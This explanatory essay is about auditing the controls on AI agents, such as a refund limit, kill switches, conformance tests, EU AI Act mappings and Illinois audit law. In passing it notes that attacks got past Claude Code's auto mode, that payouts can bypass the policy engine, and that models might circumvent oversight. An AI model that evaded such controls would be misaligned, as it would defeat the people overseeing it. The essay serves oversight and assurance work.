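Suppose the provider's ledger for 90 days contains 41,000 refunds, none above 100 euros. This shows that the requirement held for refunds through that provider, but not that the limit was responsible. If nobody asked for more than 100 euros, the ledger would look the same with the limit switched off. If the tool server's log also shows 200 refusals of larger requests, that is evidence that the limit had an effect.

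Sampling can miss a short lapse. Suppose the limit stood at 1,000 euros on five of the 90 days and an auditor checks the setting on 25 days chosen at random. The probability of missing all five is:

(65/90) × (64/89) × (63/88) × (62/87) × (61/86) ≈ 19%

A complete history of changes to the setting would show the lapse at once. The engineer who can change the limit must not be able to edit that history; otherwise, the auditor would be relying on the person under review.

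### Depth and coverage

NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), known as SP 800-53A, describes how thorough a test is by its depth and coverage, each of which has three levels. Depth is how much the tester knows about the inside of the system. Coverage is how many things the tester tries and how the tester chooses them.

| Level | Depth | Coverage | What the result supports |
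|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Black box: no knowledge of the internal structure | A representative sample | The control is in place and free of obvious errors. |
| Focused | Grey box: some knowledge, such as the high-level design | The sample, plus items that matter especially | There are also increased grounds for confidence that it is correct and works as intended. |
| Comprehensive | White box: substantial knowledge, including source code | A sufficiently large sample, plus items that matter especially | There are further grounds for confidence that it works on an ongoing and consistent basis. |

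This edition was replaced by Revision 5 in 2022, but NIST's glossary entry for *comprehensive testing* attributes the same white-box definition to Revision 5.

The shop's probe is roughly "focused" on both the depth and coverage scales, because the tester knew which tools lead to the payment provider and deliberately chose amounts at the limit. The scales are independent, so a tester who read every line of the refund tool's code but never tried the cancellation tool would have great depth and poor coverage.

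The wording in the comprehensive row seems too generous for a one-day test. A tester with white-box knowledge of the server on 16 November still doesn't know what the limit will be on 25 December. For a claim about ongoing operation, the auditor's requirement of a stated period is a better guide than the tester's knowledge of the code.

NIST's two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", also lose information that a probe report should keep. Ross and Pillitteri allow "other than satisfied" to mean that the assessor couldn't obtain enough information. From that finding, a buyer can't tell whether the limit or the ledger connection is broken, so the shop should report "fail" and "inconclusive" separately. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) warns, in the announcement of the Revision 5 draft, that control assessments are not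 about "checklists, simple pass/fail results".

### Self-assessment and independent testing

Microsoft's comparison of its Agent Governance Toolkit with the Agentic Trust Framework, an outside list of 25 requirements for trustworthy agents, is a self-assessment. Microsoft calls it "NOT a validated certification or third-party audit" and tells organizations to carry out their own assessments with qualified auditors. That is a clear disclaimer, and the document is also fairly open about gaps. For example, it reports that:

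- packages use different names for the field that identifies the agent, which makes it harder to attribute actions
- the record of an agent's normal behaviour exists only in memory, so it doesn't last from one session to the next
- the filter for personal data relies on fixed text patterns

The headline count of partially met requirements is one higher than the individual ratings support, probably because the table of gaps has a seventh row, about weaker signing in the .NET package, that doesn't belong to any numbered requirement. Microsoft also rates data lineage as partially met in one place and lists it as met in another. These errors are small, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them.

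For most requirements, Microsoft's evidence is the location of a source file or function. The kill switch requirement counts as fully met because the toolkit has a `KillSwitch.kill()` function, a command that triggers it, six reasons for stopping an agent, and a way to hand over or undo unfinished work. This evidence doesn't show how long effects continue after a stop. Prompt injection prevention counts as fully met because the toolkit has several scanners and more than 12 detection patterns, but Microsoft gives no attack success rate. The evidence for "transaction limits" covers running costs, numbers of tool calls and similar budgets, but not limits on payment amounts, such as the shop's refund limit.

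A list of files makes a design review faster because a reviewer with source access can go straight to the right function and read it, but the list is not a test result.

Self-assessment has advantages because the developer knows the code, can test every release and doesn't have to negotiate access. But even an honest developer who forgot about cancellations when writing the limit will probably forget about them when writing the probe. An independent tester may think of a different route and has less reason to call an awkward result inconclusive.

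Independence doesn't guarantee a better test, though. The outside evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned found no successful attack, but Johann Rehberger reported several soon afterwards. An outsider who uses the vendor's test cases and ledger export adds little. The shop should let an independent tester choose some of the cases and read the provider's ledger directly.

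Ross and Pillitteri accept assessments by developers, system owners and auditors alike, and they encourage assessors to reuse product tests. A laboratory can justify examining a product in depth if hundreds of thousands of systems will use it. The shop could rely on such a test for the policy engine and focus its own effort on checking whether every payout goes through that engine.

### Published conformance claims

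Microsoft's conformance scheme shows why published claims are attractive. Two suppliers who claim the same level are supposed to have run the same test files, so a buyer can compare them. Each test name includes a section of the specification, so a failure shows which requirement the software breaks. Anyone with the code can rerun the tests after an update for little more than the cost of computer time. An auditor's signed letter has none of these advantages, and a vendor's assurance that its product is "secure" is weaker evidence than the letter.

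Buyers may take a conformance claim to mean more than the tests establish. Microsoft writes that regulated buyers and auditors ask "can you prove the agent was governed?" and presents a conformance claim as the way to answer. The tests, however, cover the package, not the deployment. For example, one Baseline requirement forbids any path that bypasses the policy check, but a test of the package can't confirm that the shop's cancellation tool goes through that check. Microsoft gives no evidence of how buyers read these claims, but its wording encourages them to assume that a claim covers the deployment too.

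Defenders could answer that people misread every certificate and that better wording would fix this. That seems right, because withholding test results would leave buyers with only sales material. But the wording does have to improve, because a listing requires only the adopter's name, the implementation, the level, a link to test evidence and a contact. The adopter doesn't have to state an expiry date or which paths in its deployment go through the toolkit.

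Microsoft also describes TRACE, a signed record that combines the policy version, a hardware measurement and a transcript of the tool calls. An outsider can verify it without trusting the operator. For the shop, it would be good evidence for the configuration field. But it wouldn't reveal that somebody had signed a policy with a limit of 1,000 euros, and the transcript would omit any payout that bypassed the toolkit.

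### The mapping to the EU AI Act

In a table, Microsoft maps its conformance levels to several laws and standards, including three articles of the EU AI Act. It calls the table "indicative" and leaves the decision to the buyer's lawyers, but the heading of the last column refers to what conformance "satisfies". The 2024 text of those articles requires more than the toolkit can supply.

| Article | What Microsoft counts | What the article requires |
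|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A policy engine that covers high-risk actions | A continuous process, over the system's whole life, that identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and adopts measures against them |
| 12, record-keeping | A tamper-evident audit log | Automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime, including those that help to identify risks and monitor operation |
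| 14, human oversight | Decisions that send an action to a person for approval | People who can understand the system's limits, resist over-reliance on it, override its output and stop it |

A policy engine can be one of the measures under Article 9, but someone has to identify the risks before writing the policy. The mapping uses "high-risk" for actions, while the Act uses it for categories of AI system. All three articles apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary refund agent probably isn't one.

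Microsoft's label for Article 12 is "tamper-evident logging". The article's text contains nothing about tamper evidence, so the hash chain goes beyond it. Whether the log contains the right events depends on the deployment.

The mapping for Article 14 relies on a requirement that the policy engine return one of five permitted decisions, two of which can lead to human approval. A conformance test can check that the engine returns only those five decisions, but not that Ana receives the request, understands it and has time to refuse. Although the toolkit could help a company comply with each article, a passing test suite doesn't show that the company complies with any of them.

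### What Illinois requires of auditors

Illinois now requires some AI developers to pay for an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July, and that its annual audit requirement goes further than the laws of California and New York. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from developers' own documentation to independent verification.

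The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't apply to the shop, because its audit duty falls on developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had, with their affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with that framework and the related publication duties.

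To keep the audit independent, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of these models, and to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

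The auditor's report must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, any material deviations, and any conflicts of interest. It must also assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail. The statute's only example is the appointment and authority of senior staff, so the term seems to refer mainly to how the company manages itself. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

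The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied", which allows for some breaches. By contrast, a single payout of 150 euros makes the claim about the shop's refund limit false. The statute also doesn't require the auditor to run a probe, and leaves the choice of methods to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

The law does not name any of the six agent controls. The closest provision requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that models circumvent oversight. The developer must also comply with its framework. If the framework promises that operators can stop every internal agent within five seconds, the auditor has to consider whether they can, and a stand-down drill would be a sensible way to test this.
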